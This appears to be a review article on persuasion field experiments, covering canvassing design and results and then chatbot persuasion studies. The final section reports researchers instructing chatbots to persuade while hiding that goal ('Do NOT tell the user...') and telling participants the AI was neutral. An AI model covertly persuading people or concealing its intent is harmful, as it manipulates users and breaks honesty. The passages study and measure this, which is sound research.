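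Canvassing makes this easier because the conversations can begin in the same way. The canvasser asks for the person on the list, confirms who it is and records the contact before mentioning the treatment or placebo topic. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) used placebos of about one minute on topics such as news habits or housing. Only about 70 percent of the people canvassers reached in the full-treatment group stayed to the end of their conversation, which was about immigration. The main analysis included the others too. Dropping them would have left patient or sympathetic people overrepresented in the treatment group, because the full conversation took 11 minutes and the placebo about one.

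In a chatbot study that pays people to chat, c is close to 1, so a placebo conversation adds almost no precision. It is still useful if some participants quit partway through, provided that it is about as long and demanding as the persuasive conversation.

### The baseline survey

Broockman and colleagues recommend a design in which researchers mail voters invitations to a baseline survey, and canvassers then visit only those who complete it.

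Surveying people before canvassing them prevents a lot of wasted work. Broockman and colleagues assume that 7 percent of people respond to a first survey, but that 75 percent of those who complete one online survey will complete another. Without a baseline survey, about 13 of every 14 canvassing conversations would be with people who never give the researcher an answer.

A baseline also removes noise. People's opinions differ enormously before anyone knocks on their doors, and those differences can hide a small effect. If the researcher knows where each person started, only the part of the later answer that the earlier ones failed to predict still counts as noise. Let ρ² be the share of variation in the later answers that the baseline answers predict. With both a placebo and a baseline, the variance is:

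4σ² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ (N × c × r)

N is the number of people who completed the baseline, and r is the response rate among them. A ρ² of 0.5 halves the number of people needed for the same precision, and a ρ² of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

The drawback is that researchers have to survey everyone before they know who will open the door. At a contact rate of 25 percent, they pay for four baseline surveys for each person canvassers reach. Without a placebo, the experiment would need four times as many people for the same precision, so the baseline surveys would cost four times as much.

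### Several questions instead of one

A baseline is useful to the extent that it predicts later answers. A single survey question predicts them poorly because responses are noisy. Combining several questions on the same subject into an index cancels out many of the random errors.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that half the variance in each answer reflects a stable opinion and the other half is random error. Answers to the same question in two surveys will then have a correlation of 0.5. If we average k such questions, the stable part stays the same and the error variance falls to 1/k of its former size, so the correlation becomes k ÷ (k + 1). The correlation is 0.8 with four questions and 0.9 with nine. Real questions don't all measure exactly the same thing, so the gain is usually smaller.

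In a study of attitudes to abortion, Broockman and colleagues found an average correlation (ρ) of 0.5 for single questions and 0.9 for an index. Using the index instead of a single question therefore cuts the remaining noise, 1 − ρ², from 0.75 to 0.19, so the experiment needs only about a quarter as many people.

That may be a favorable case. When Broockman and colleagues surveyed people twice about vaccination, ρ² was 0.50 for single questions online and 0.75 for an index, so using the index only halves the required sample. Elsewhere they report values between 0.41 and 0.70 for single questions about abortion, which would also leave an index less room for improvement. An index still helps, but researchers should measure how much it helps for their own subject before choosing a sample size.

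### An online survey of people from a known list

Asking more questions by telephone is expensive because someone has to read each one aloud. Broockman and colleagues received quotes of about $5 for a completed survey of seven questions and $10 for one of 13. Online, they paid people $5 to answer more than 50 questions.

Online surveys also keep more people in the study than telephone surveys do. Researchers collect email addresses in the first survey and offer gift cards to encourage people to return. In a national test, Broockman and colleagues found that 71 percent of people invited to a second online survey completed it, compared with 36 percent for a second telephone survey.

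They recommend recruiting from a list drawn up in advance, such as the voter file, rather than advertising for volunteers. The list shows who declined, though it doesn't make people more willing to take part. The researcher can then compare the people who joined with everyone invited, at least on age, party registration, past voting and whatever else the list contains. People who volunteer through an advertisement don't come from a defined group, so the researcher can't make the same comparison for them.

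Recruiting this way takes a lot of mail. If each letter costs 35 cents at a nonprofit rate and 7 percent of recipients respond, each baseline response costs $5.

### Why the practices work better together

Broockman and colleagues compared designs for a canvassing experiment that has two follow-up surveys, a contact rate of 25 percent and a target standard error of 0.045 standard deviations. The costs below are based on their formulas and example values and exclude fixed costs such as training canvassers and buying the voter list.

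| Design | Cost |
|---|---|
| Traditional: telephone, one question, no baseline, no placebo | $1,006,000 |
| Online survey only | $1,006,000 |
| Several questions only | $1,326,000 |
| Baseline only | $768,000 |
| Placebo only | $363,000 |
| Baseline, several questions and online survey | $113,000 |
| Placebo, baseline and online survey, with one question | $79,000 |
| All four | $20,000 |

Of the four practices, only the placebo saves much money on its own. Moving the survey online by itself doesn't change the cost, and adding questions to a telephone survey raises it when there is no baseline survey for them to improve. Using all four practices costs $20,000, whereas it would cost about $365,000 if each cut the cost by the same percentage in combination as it does alone.

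The difference arises because each practice makes the others cheaper or more useful. The index makes the baseline a better predictor. The online format makes the index affordable and brings more people back for the follow-up. The baseline spares canvassers placebo conversations with people who will never answer a survey, and it makes each remaining conversation more informative. With the example values, the baseline reduces the cost of the placebo conversations to (1 − 0.81) × 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.8 percent of what it would otherwise be.

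The full design is also much smaller than the traditional one. Researchers mail about 29,000 letters and get 2,027 baseline responses. Canvassers visit all of the respondents, reach about 507 and give half of those the real treatment. About 380 people then answer each follow-up survey. The traditional design would require canvassers to try nearly 229,000 people and hold about 57,000 persuasive conversations, compared with about 250 in the full design. The smaller experiment also has an ethical advantage, because one of the traditional size could affect an election.

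Some of the example values are optimistic. Kalla and Broockman recruited 3.6 percent of the voters they invited, and the rate in the Miami trial was about 2.7 percent, as they explained in Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). At 2.7 percent, each baseline response costs about $13 in postage. If nothing else changes, the total rises from $20,000 to about $36,000, still 96 percent below the traditional cost.

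An experiment with a standard error of 0.045 has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.125 standard deviations, but detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people.

The four practices don't all suit every study. A researcher who mails leaflets cannot see who reads them, so a placebo wouldn't identify the people reached. For a health campaign in Liberia, Broockman and colleagues calculated that a short telephone survey with a baseline and a placebo would be cheapest, because an online survey would require giving many people internet access. They released their data and planning software that other researchers can use to make the same calculation for their own projects. But adoption was slow, and *Field Experiments with Survey Outcomes* (2021), a handbook chapter on the framework, still described the four practices as uncommon.

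### Which assumptions researchers can check

The placebo comparison depends on canvassers reaching the same kinds of people in both groups. But a canvasser who cares about abortion and finds recycling dull may try harder at the doors assigned to the abortion conversation, or record contacts differently in the two groups. Keeping canvassers unaware of the assignment until someone opens the door would help. A baseline survey also lets researchers look for the problem afterward by comparing the two groups' contact rates, and then the baseline opinions of the people reached in each.

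Broockman and colleagues ran an abortion experiment in which canvassers reached 699 people and the researchers found no effect. They tested whether 23 baseline variables, including each person's religion, party and earlier answers on abortion, could predict who had been in the treatment group. Together, the variables did no better than chance. The F-statistic was 0.51, and random assignment produces a value of about 1 on average.

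They repeated the check among the people who answered the follow-up surveys, to look for differential attrition. About 80 percent of those reached answered each survey. The baseline variables again did not predict who was in which group (F = 0.64 and 0.70).

These checks cannot rule out small differences between the groups, especially with only several hundred people, or differences in something the baseline survey didn't ask about. But the baseline answers in this experiment predicted 81 percent of the variation in later opinions, so a hidden difference could affect the results much less than if only age and party were known. The same answers also allow a more believable correction if the groups turn out to be unequal.

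Researchers have a harder time checking whether the placebo itself changes the outcome. They need a third group that gets no visit, as in Denver, and comparing that group with the placebo group brings back the problem of low contact rates that the placebo was supposed to solve. So they mostly have to choose a placebo topic that is unlikely to affect the outcome. Recycling seems safe in a study of abortion, but would be a poor choice in a study of climate policy.

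### Keeping the survey separate from the visit

People surveyed about the same subject before and after a visit might connect the survey with the canvasser. They may then give the answers they think the researchers want, a demand effect that looks exactly like persuasion.

Researchers therefore present the survey as unrelated to the visit. Broockman and Kalla (2016) described theirs as a broad university opinion survey, and every wave included dozens of questions on other subjects and only a few about transgender people. The canvassers introduced themselves as volunteers for a local advocacy group and did not mention a survey. Unrelated questions add little to the cost of an online survey.

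Broockman and Kalla also checked people's responses for signs of suspicion and found none. In their later immigration experiment, they read the comments people left at the end of the survey and asked canvassers whether anyone had mentioned a connection between the survey and the canvassing, and nobody had. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because people who guess a study's purpose have little reason to say so. The abortion experiment provides better evidence. It used the same kind of repeated survey and found no effect, so the method doesn't automatically produce favorable answers. Still, people might be more eager to please a canvasser they liked, and a single null result can't rule that out.

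Keeping the survey and the visit separate requires mild deception. People agree to take a survey but not to receive a visit that is part of the same study, and telling them about the connection would defeat the purpose of the separation. Nickerson argued that consent is not a concern in experiments run with political groups, because the groups would contact voters anyway and the researcher only randomizes whom they contact. This is a reasonable defense of the persuasive visits, but it works less well for the placebo visits, which exist only for the research, although they take about a minute and require very little effort.

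### Whose opinions the experiment measures

The estimate applies to people who join a survey, open the door and then answer another survey, and few people do all three. For their immigration experiment, Kalla and Broockman invited 217,600 voters to a baseline survey, and 7,870 completed it. Canvassers reached 2,374 of them, and 1,578 answered the first follow-up survey, which is 0.7 percent of the people invited.

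Broockman and colleagues examined how unusual such volunteers are. In early 2016 they randomly selected 46,720 registered voters across the United States, mailed some of them invitations to an online survey, and invited others to a telephone survey.

| | Voter list | Online respondents | Telephone respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 51 | 52 | 59 |
| Voted in 2014 | 52% | 68% | 70% |
| White | 74% | 81% | 81% |
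| Black | 7.9% | 3.5% | 7.9% |

Both groups of respondents voted more than the people on the list. The online group was closer in age but included less than half the expected share of Black voters. In addition, 59 percent of the online group had a college degree, compared with about 34 percent of registered voters in a major national survey.

Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but this makes their estimates less precise. By the second wave, weighting the online sample to match the voter list increased the variance by about 17 percent. For the telephone sample, the increase was 71 to 85 percent, depending on the method. The online survey was therefore better than the usual telephone survey. But weighting can only correct for traits on the list, not for curiosity, trust in universities or willingness to talk with strangers, all of which might affect how people respond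 to a canvasser.

The resulting error could go in either direction. According to some theories of persuasion, educated, well-informed people are harder to sway, in which case these experiments underestimate the effect on the public. Kalla and Broockman found some support for this, since weighting their sample to resemble the voter list usually made the estimated effects larger. But people who agree to surveys and answer the door may also be unusually open to conversation, which would lead the experiments to overestimate the effect.

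The repeated surveys may change people too. Someone who has just answered questions about immigration might listen more closely when a canvasser raises the subject. A researcher could test this by giving the baseline survey to a random subset of people, a design psychologists have used since the 1940s. People may also remember their answers from one follow-up survey and repeat them in the next, which would make a fading effect seem to last. Broockman and colleagues suggest varying the timing of the surveys at random, or surveying some new people in the later waves.

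## What repeated canvassing experiments found

### The Miami experiment

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County banned discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public accommodations. Gay and transgender rights groups feared a backlash, so volunteers and staff from the Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE, a South Florida group, canvassed voters door to door. Broockman and Kalla randomized these visits and used all four design practices they recommend.

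The canvassers used deep canvassing, a longer doorstep conversation in which canvasser and voter exchange personal stories without judgment. They told voters that the county might vote on repealing the law, asked what they thought, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They also explained what "transgender" means. Then they asked each voter to describe a time when other people had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's lives. Finally, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind. The conversation took about ten minutes. In the placebo group, canvassers talked about recycling.

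| Stage of the Miami experiment | People |
|---|---|
| Invited by mail to a baseline survey | 68,378 |
| Completed it and entered the experiment | 1,825 |
| Came to the door, both groups combined | 501 |
| Answered the survey after 3 days | 429 |
| After 3 weeks | 399 |
| After 6 weeks | 401 |
| After 3 months | 385 |

People who had talked about transgender rights were more accepting of transgender people than the recycling group in all four follow-up surveys. They rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on the 100-point feeling thermometer. Broockman and Kalla compared this with the 8.5-point rise in Americans' average warmth toward gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The conversations worked on both Democrats and Republicans, and the 15 transgender canvassers were about as effective as the 41 who were not transgender.

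The thermometer probably makes the effect look largest. If ratings of transgender people vary about as much as the ratings of gay people in LaCour's baseline, 10 points is roughly 0.35 standard deviations. Kalla and Broockman later averaged the study's overall index across the four surveys and found an effect of 0.16 standard deviations for everyone who came to the door, or 0.22 for those who stayed long enough to give their opinion of the law.

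An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest not at all. It therefore doesn't show that one person in ten changed their mind, which is how The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reported it.

After the LaCour affair, readers had good reason to ask whether the surveys had taken place. Broockman and Kalla released their data and code, and told Retraction Watch that Gabriel Lenz, a professor in their department at Berkeley, had independently verified that the data were really collected.

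### The weaker evidence about the law

Warmer feelings toward transgender people did not at first come with more support for the law that protected them. Broockman and Kalla measured support for the law on a scale from −3 to +3 and found no difference between the groups after three days or three weeks.

Broockman and Kalla suspected a problem with the question about the law. They had avoided the word "transgender" in most of the survey because many people didn't know it, but they used it in this question without explaining it. Canvassers had explained the word only to the treatment group. Before the six-week survey, Broockman and Kalla registered this hypothesis and added a definition to the question. They also showed everyone an attack ad from a campaign against a similar law elsewhere, then asked about the law again.

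| Support for the law, with the term defined | Difference (scale points) | t-statistic | Two-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.36 | 2.20 | 0.03 |
| Six weeks, just after an attack ad | 0.40 | 1.77 | 0.08 |
| Three months | 0.30 | 1.94 | 0.05 |

The p-values in the table are calculated from the published t-statistics. For the last two results, Broockman and Kalla reported one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Both p-values are below the usual 0.05 threshold on a one-tailed test but slightly above it on a two-tailed test (the three-month p-value is 0.053 before rounding).

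A one-tailed test is defensible here because the researchers predicted the direction of the effect. They also formed their new explanation before collecting the answers they tested it on, which is much better than rewriting a hypothesis to fit old data. But they changed the question after seeing two null results, and they changed it for everyone at once. If they had kept the old wording for a random half of each group, they could have tested directly whether the definition made the difference. The Miami data are strong evidence that the conversations reduced prejudice, but only suggestive evidence that they increased support for the law.

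### Later experiments found smaller effects

Broockman and Kalla called the Miami experiment "only one study" and hoped others would repeat it. They repeated it themselves in three larger, preregistered experiments. One, about unauthorized immigrants, took place in Tennessee and California shortly before the 2018 midterm elections. The other two again addressed prejudice against transgender people, in and around Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale, first at the door and then by phone.

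| Experiment | Conversation | Effect (SD units) | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | Personal stories and a video | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Immigration | Personal stories and arguments | 0.08 | 3 to 6 months |
| Immigration | Arguments only | 0.02 (not significant) | 3 to 6 months |
| Four cities, door to door | Personal stories and a video story | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Four cities, door to door | Video story only | 0.08 | 1 month |
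| Four cities, by phone | Personal stories | 0.04 | 1 month |

*Average over the follow-up surveys for everyone who identified themselves at the door or on the phone, compared with a placebo group.*

The method worked again with different canvassers, in different places and on a second topic, but the effects were at most half the size of the Miami result. Kalla and Broockman think inexperience explains much of the difference. The Los Angeles LGBT Center had spent years refining its conversations, whereas none of the seven new partner groups had tried anything similar. For the experiments about transgender people, Kalla and Broockman had also registered in advance their view that conditions were much less favorable than in Miami.

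The Miami estimate may also have been too high. It came from 501 people, and small studies that find striking effects tend to overestimate them. The New Haven estimate for canvassing had turned out too high as well.

An effect of 0.08 is small but not trivial. In the immigration experiment, the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points (p = 0.058), so part of the change may have come from existing supporters becoming surer. Kalla and Broockman caution that a campaign would need a very large number of these conversations to shift public opinion noticeably.

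### Which part of the conversation matters

In Miami, canvassers combined a definition, a video, arguments, personal stories and sympathetic listening, so nobody could tell which of these had worked. The immigration experiment was a first attempt to separate their effects. Canvassers had the full conversation with one randomly chosen group of voters. With another group, they left out the stories but still corrected misconceptions and made the case for more inclusive policies. The shorter version had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two versions' effects was statistically significant.

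This result also makes a demand effect less likely. People in both versions talked with a canvasser who clearly favored immigrants, so if they had just wanted to please the canvasser, both groups should have given more favorable answers.

The two versions also differed in length, at 11 minutes and 5 minutes. Kalla and Broockman argue that length was not the reason, because in the four-city experiment the shorter video-only conversations did about as well as the longer ones. This supports their argument, but they acknowledge that the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

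Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, later tested three kinds of story separately. In the first, canvassers ask voters to recall an experience of their own that resembles what the other group goes through, as they did in Miami. In the second, voters talk about someone they know from that group. In the third, called perspective-getting, voters hear about a group member's experience. The evidence favored perspective-getting. Kalla told The Assembly that the canvasser's own story matters most, if it is a good one.

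The people who developed the method had expected a different result. Dave Fleischer, who founded the Los Angeles program, told The Assembly that his team had called voters back six to nine months after their conversations. The voters remembered what they had said themselves and that the canvassers were nice, but not the canvasser's story. The experiments suggest that voters don't persuade themselves by talking, though that would have been a natural conclusion from the calls. The experiments are a better guide because people can forget a story that changed their minds.

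Telling stories has proved more persuasive than listening. *Listen for a change?*, a 2025 article in *PNAS*, reports an experiment in which trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 people. The researchers independently randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened closely and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and both effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the conversation more carefully, but it did not persuade them any further, and the story worked just as well without it.

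However, these conversations were arranged video calls. A voter who feels judged on a doorstep can end the conversation before the story begins, so good listening might still help canvassers by keeping the conversation going.

Sharing a background with the voter doesn't seem to help either. In *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) combined data from six canvassing experiments and separately analyzed two video-call experiments. They also surveyed a small group of academics and campaign professionals, 80 percent of whom expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race. In the canvassing data, the estimated advantage was 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. The average effect of the conversations was about 0.10 standard deviations, which is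 somewhat high because the six experiments don't include the clearest failure of deep canvassing.

### Abortion and jail policy

That failure was the abortion experiment that Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon used to demonstrate their design. In 2015, volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center visited voters in parts of Los Angeles County that had voted against abortion access in ballot measures. The conversations again lasted about ten minutes, but this time the volunteers asked voters to talk about mistakes in their own relationships, hoping to reduce the stigma around abortion and increase support for keeping it legal.

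Neither had changed one week or five weeks later. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 0.05 standard deviations, less than a third of the Miami effect. Inexperience cannot explain this, because the same organization had developed the method and helped run the Miami canvass. The topic is a more likely explanation, since many Miami voters had barely thought about transgender people, while most adults have heard the arguments about abortion for decades. The story prompt may also have been poor, and a single experiment cannot separate these explanations.

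*Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* describes a later experiment in which 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England listened for the moral values each voter brought up, then built their case around those values. For example, a canvasser might tell a voter who had mentioned fairness that women who end a pregnancy deserve fair treatment. Among 1,034 voters, the conversations greatly increased interest in taking action, such as writing to Congress, but there was only some evidence that they changed policy views.

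A randomized experiment on jail policy produced a different kind of mixed result. Brock-Petroshius's dissertation, *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, describes how a community organization held more than 1,400 deep canvassing conversations in majority-white neighborhoods of Los Angeles County to build support for jailing fewer people. Half of the persuasive conversations openly addressed racism against Black people in the criminal justice system, and half did not mention race.

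*Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), the journal article on the experiment, reports that both versions increased support after one week. Talking about racism did not cause the backlash that earlier research might have predicted. But the effects were limited after people saw a counter-message and after six months. If the researchers had stopped measuring after one week, as many persuasion studies do, the experiment would have looked like a clear success.

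County voters had also recently seen a campaign on the subject. In November 2020 they passed Measure J, which set aside 10 percent of unrestricted county funds for community resources and alternatives to incarceration, according to the Russell Sage Foundation.

### Forty-nine experiments on candidate choice

All of these experiments were about groups or policies. Campaigns mostly want to know whether they can change how people vote, and the evidence on that is much more discouraging. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing studies of canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising with nine of their own. They describe all 49 as field experiments, although a few, including two of their own, were not randomized. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in a general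 election was zero.

Visits and calls in the last two months before an election had an average effect of 0.58 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). Most of this evidence came from the new studies, which followed the design Broockman and Kalla had used in Miami and were done in partnership with a national canvassing organization. In the randomized experiments measured close to the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations (standard error 0.020).

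Poor canvassing doesn't explain the result. The same organization raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, its visits increased support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. Visits from other canvassers don't explain the result either, since the vast majority of voters had received no other persuasive visit.

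Some campaigns did change people's preferences when contact came months before the election and surveys followed soon after. Four studies tracked those changes over time.

| Study | Early contact, early survey | Early contact, late survey | Late contact, late survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | +1.6 (2.2) |
| Television ads, governor | +5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | +1.2 (1.8) |
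| Canvassing, Ohio senator | +5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, state legislature (special election) | +5.8 (2.4) | +1.9 (3.4) | Not measured |

*Effect on support for the candidate, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.*

The early gains had apparently disappeared by the election, and the same kind of contact had no effect when campaigns repeated it later. The television effect was gone within a week. All four studies suggest that the effects fade, but each is weak evidence on its own. In the special election, for instance, the late estimate of 1.9 points is so imprecise that the original effect might have survived in full.

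Early contact did not always work either. In Ohio, a June canvass about the Senate race had no measurable effect. Conversations in late summer helped the canvassers' Senate candidate but had no measurable effect on the presidential race, which the canvassers also discussed.

Kalla and Broockman discuss three possible exceptions close to an election but warn that they may be flukes. In one, during Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and then sent mail only to those who shared its views. Many of them hadn't realized that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The mail moved their votes by 3.9 points. Few campaigns can do this, because it requires a candidate who disagrees with voters on an important issue and a way to find the voters who don't know that.

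### Why both sets of results can be right

Deep canvassing had larger effects than candidate canvassing, and small samples alone don't explain the difference. The immigration and candidate experiments used nearly the same design and averaged their effects over the same kind of people, those who came to the door and gave their names. The conversations with stories about immigration had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, or about 4 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. In the 2016 candidate experiments, the top of the confidence interval was about 0.03 standard deviations.

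However, the canvassers also used different methods. Those who talked about candidates asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained where the candidates stood on it. This resembles the arguments-only conversation, which had no detectable effect on views of immigration either, so the lack of stories in the candidate conversations may explain some of the difference. But the method can't explain all of it, because much the same candidate script worked in the Philadelphia primary and deep canvassing failed on abortion.

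Kalla and Broockman put more weight on party labels. In a general election, most voters can choose by party alone, and few hold views that would lead them to vote against their party, so a canvasser can tell them little that would change their vote. The pooled experiments found clear effects in primaries and ballot measures, where the ballot has no party labels.

Timing matters because of what else voters hear. Months before an election, a canvasser may be the first person to mention a candidate's record, and can make one issue seem especially important for a while. By the fall, news coverage and both campaigns have brought up every major issue, so voters who had the early conversation no longer differ in their views from everyone else. This could also explain why the Ohio canvassers changed voters' opinions of a Senate candidate but not of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whom voters had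 already heard a lot about.

Competing messages don't always erase an effect. The change in attitudes toward immigrants lasted an average of four and a half months, through a campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned of a migrant caravan. In the four-city experiments, the effects were essentially unchanged after people watched an opposing ad. The jail policy effects held up less well. An ad shown once in a survey is a much milder test than a real campaign, where messages are repeated for weeks and party leaders tell their supporters what to think.

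One trial did combine deep canvassing with candidate choice. Canvassers for People's Action (2020), a progressive campaign group, phoned voters in July 2020 to exchange stories and make the case for Joe Biden. Broockman and Kalla found that 695 completed conversations improved Biden's margin over Trump by 3.1 points among the people reached (p = 0.03). The trial was not randomized. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how opinions changed among people who did and didn't have a conversation, so the estimate could be wrong if those groups would have changed differently anyway.

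People's Action estimated that its program was 102 times as effective per person as the average presidential persuasion program. That ratio means little when the average is close to zero. Timing also weakens the comparison, because the follow-up survey came about six days after the calls and more than three months before the election, when even ordinary canvassing sometimes appears to work. The group published its summary in September, too early to know whether any of the gain would last until people voted.

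## How AI persuasion experiments are run and what they report

A canvassing experiment requires a voter list, thousands of letters, trained volunteers and weeks of visits. Most AI persuasion studies are survey experiments that participants complete on their computers in one sitting.

### A typical experiment, step by step

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three very large experiments that used nearly the same procedure. The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person wrote a few sentences about something they would change in the world, and an AI model screened out anyone whose answer was incoherent.

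A computer then picked a political position at random, such as reaching net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They also explained their view in their own words.

Next, the computer assigned most people to a chatbot that argued for the position. In the control group, most people had a placebo conversation with a chatbot about something like cats, dogs or working from home. Participants had to take at least two turns and could take up to ten. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Right afterward, everyone answered the same three questions again.

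The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their first ratings. Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuasive group ends at 60, and the control group ends at 51. The effect is then 9 points rather than 10, because people's answers would have risen by one point anyway.

### What researchers tell the chatbot and the participants

Researchers control the chatbot through a prompt, written instructions that participants don't see. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed theirs to win people over to a position, or to strengthen their support if they already agreed. They also told it, "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." Each prompt included one of eight strategies, chosen at random, among them presenting facts, telling stories, deep canvassing and simply being as persuasive as possible.

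Before talking to a chatbot, participants in Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) said which candidate they preferred, how likely they were to vote and which issue or personal quality mattered most to them. They also wrote about why it mattered. In most versions of the experiment, the researchers put these answers into the chatbot's prompt and told it to be positive, respectful and factual while promoting its candidate.

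Accounts conflict on what these participants knew. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But in their detailed description of the US experiment, Lin and colleagues write that they told people the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, and revealed its real instructions only at the end. Their own description is the better evidence. People may be less guarded with a supposedly neutral assistant than with a canvasser who says which group sent her.

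### Three large studies

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer chatbots with campaign advertisements. Kalla also ran many of the canvassing experiments.

| | Lin and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK | 19,145 |
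| Subject | Candidates in national elections | 707 political positions | Minimum wage; college tuition for immigrants |
| Comparison group | Chatbot for the opposing candidate | Mostly a chat on an unrelated topic | Mostly an unrelated 30-second video |
| Conversation | Three rounds (US) | Two to ten turns | Up to 500 seconds |

The total of 76,977 counts some people more than once, because many took part in more than one of the three experiments.

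#### Elections in three countries

Both chatbots in the US experiment moved voters toward the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Lin and colleagues measured the shift mainly with a 0-to-100 scale of preference between the two candidates. They also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, and their answers to that question are easier to interpret.

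| Candidate | Difference in vote share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| Trump (US) | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

*Share intending to vote for each candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot, minus the share after talking with the opponent's, in percentage points. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots with the standard instructions.*

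None of these experiments had a neutral group, so each difference combines two effects. The 3.1-point difference in support for Harris estimates how much the Harris chatbot raised her support plus how much the Trump chatbot lowered it, each compared with a neutral conversation. Her support rose by 2.1 points during conversations with the Harris chatbot, which suggests that the Trump chatbot accounted for the other point. But without a neutral group, nobody knows how much the answers would have changed just from asking people twice.

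The effects were much smaller in the United States than in Canada or Poland, possibly because American voters already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris. Canvassers in Ohio had also failed to change opinions in a presidential race. But the experiments in the three countries also differed in their participants, timing and instructions, so they can't show that familiarity with the candidates was the reason.

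In Canada, the researchers told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence. This reduced the effect on support for Poilievre from 9.8 points to about 3, but made no clear difference for Carney.

Lin and colleagues included a neutral chatbot in a smaller experiment with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. They used it only for people who began with strong views, and compared those people with similar people who talked with a chatbot that disagreed with them.

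#### Nineteen models and 707 positions

In the British experiments, persuasive conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points on the 100-point scale. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the average was 15.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Larger models did better, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. But later training by the developer could matter more. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version that was probably the same size.

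Chatbots told to present facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. The deep canvassing prompt was less persuasive than this basic instruction. That is weak evidence against deep canvassing itself, because the prompt emphasized listening to the user and then offering evidence, and a chatbot has no personal story to exchange. Giving the chatbot information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

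The researchers also looked for the most persuasive combinations of model, training, prompt and personal information. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to have the largest effects. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

In two British experiments, some participants read a 200-word message from an AI model instead of talking with it. The messages moved people 6.1 and 6.9 points, and conversations with the same models moved them 2.9 and 3.6 points more. A short text therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the British experiments were much larger and are better evidence that conversation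 helps.

#### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in August 2025 with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On immigration, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot, an advertisement or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the advertisement both argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for lower in-state college tuition. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5. The chatbots' advantage was somewhat smaller on the original five-point scale, where they raised support by 0.57 points and the advertisement by 0.42.

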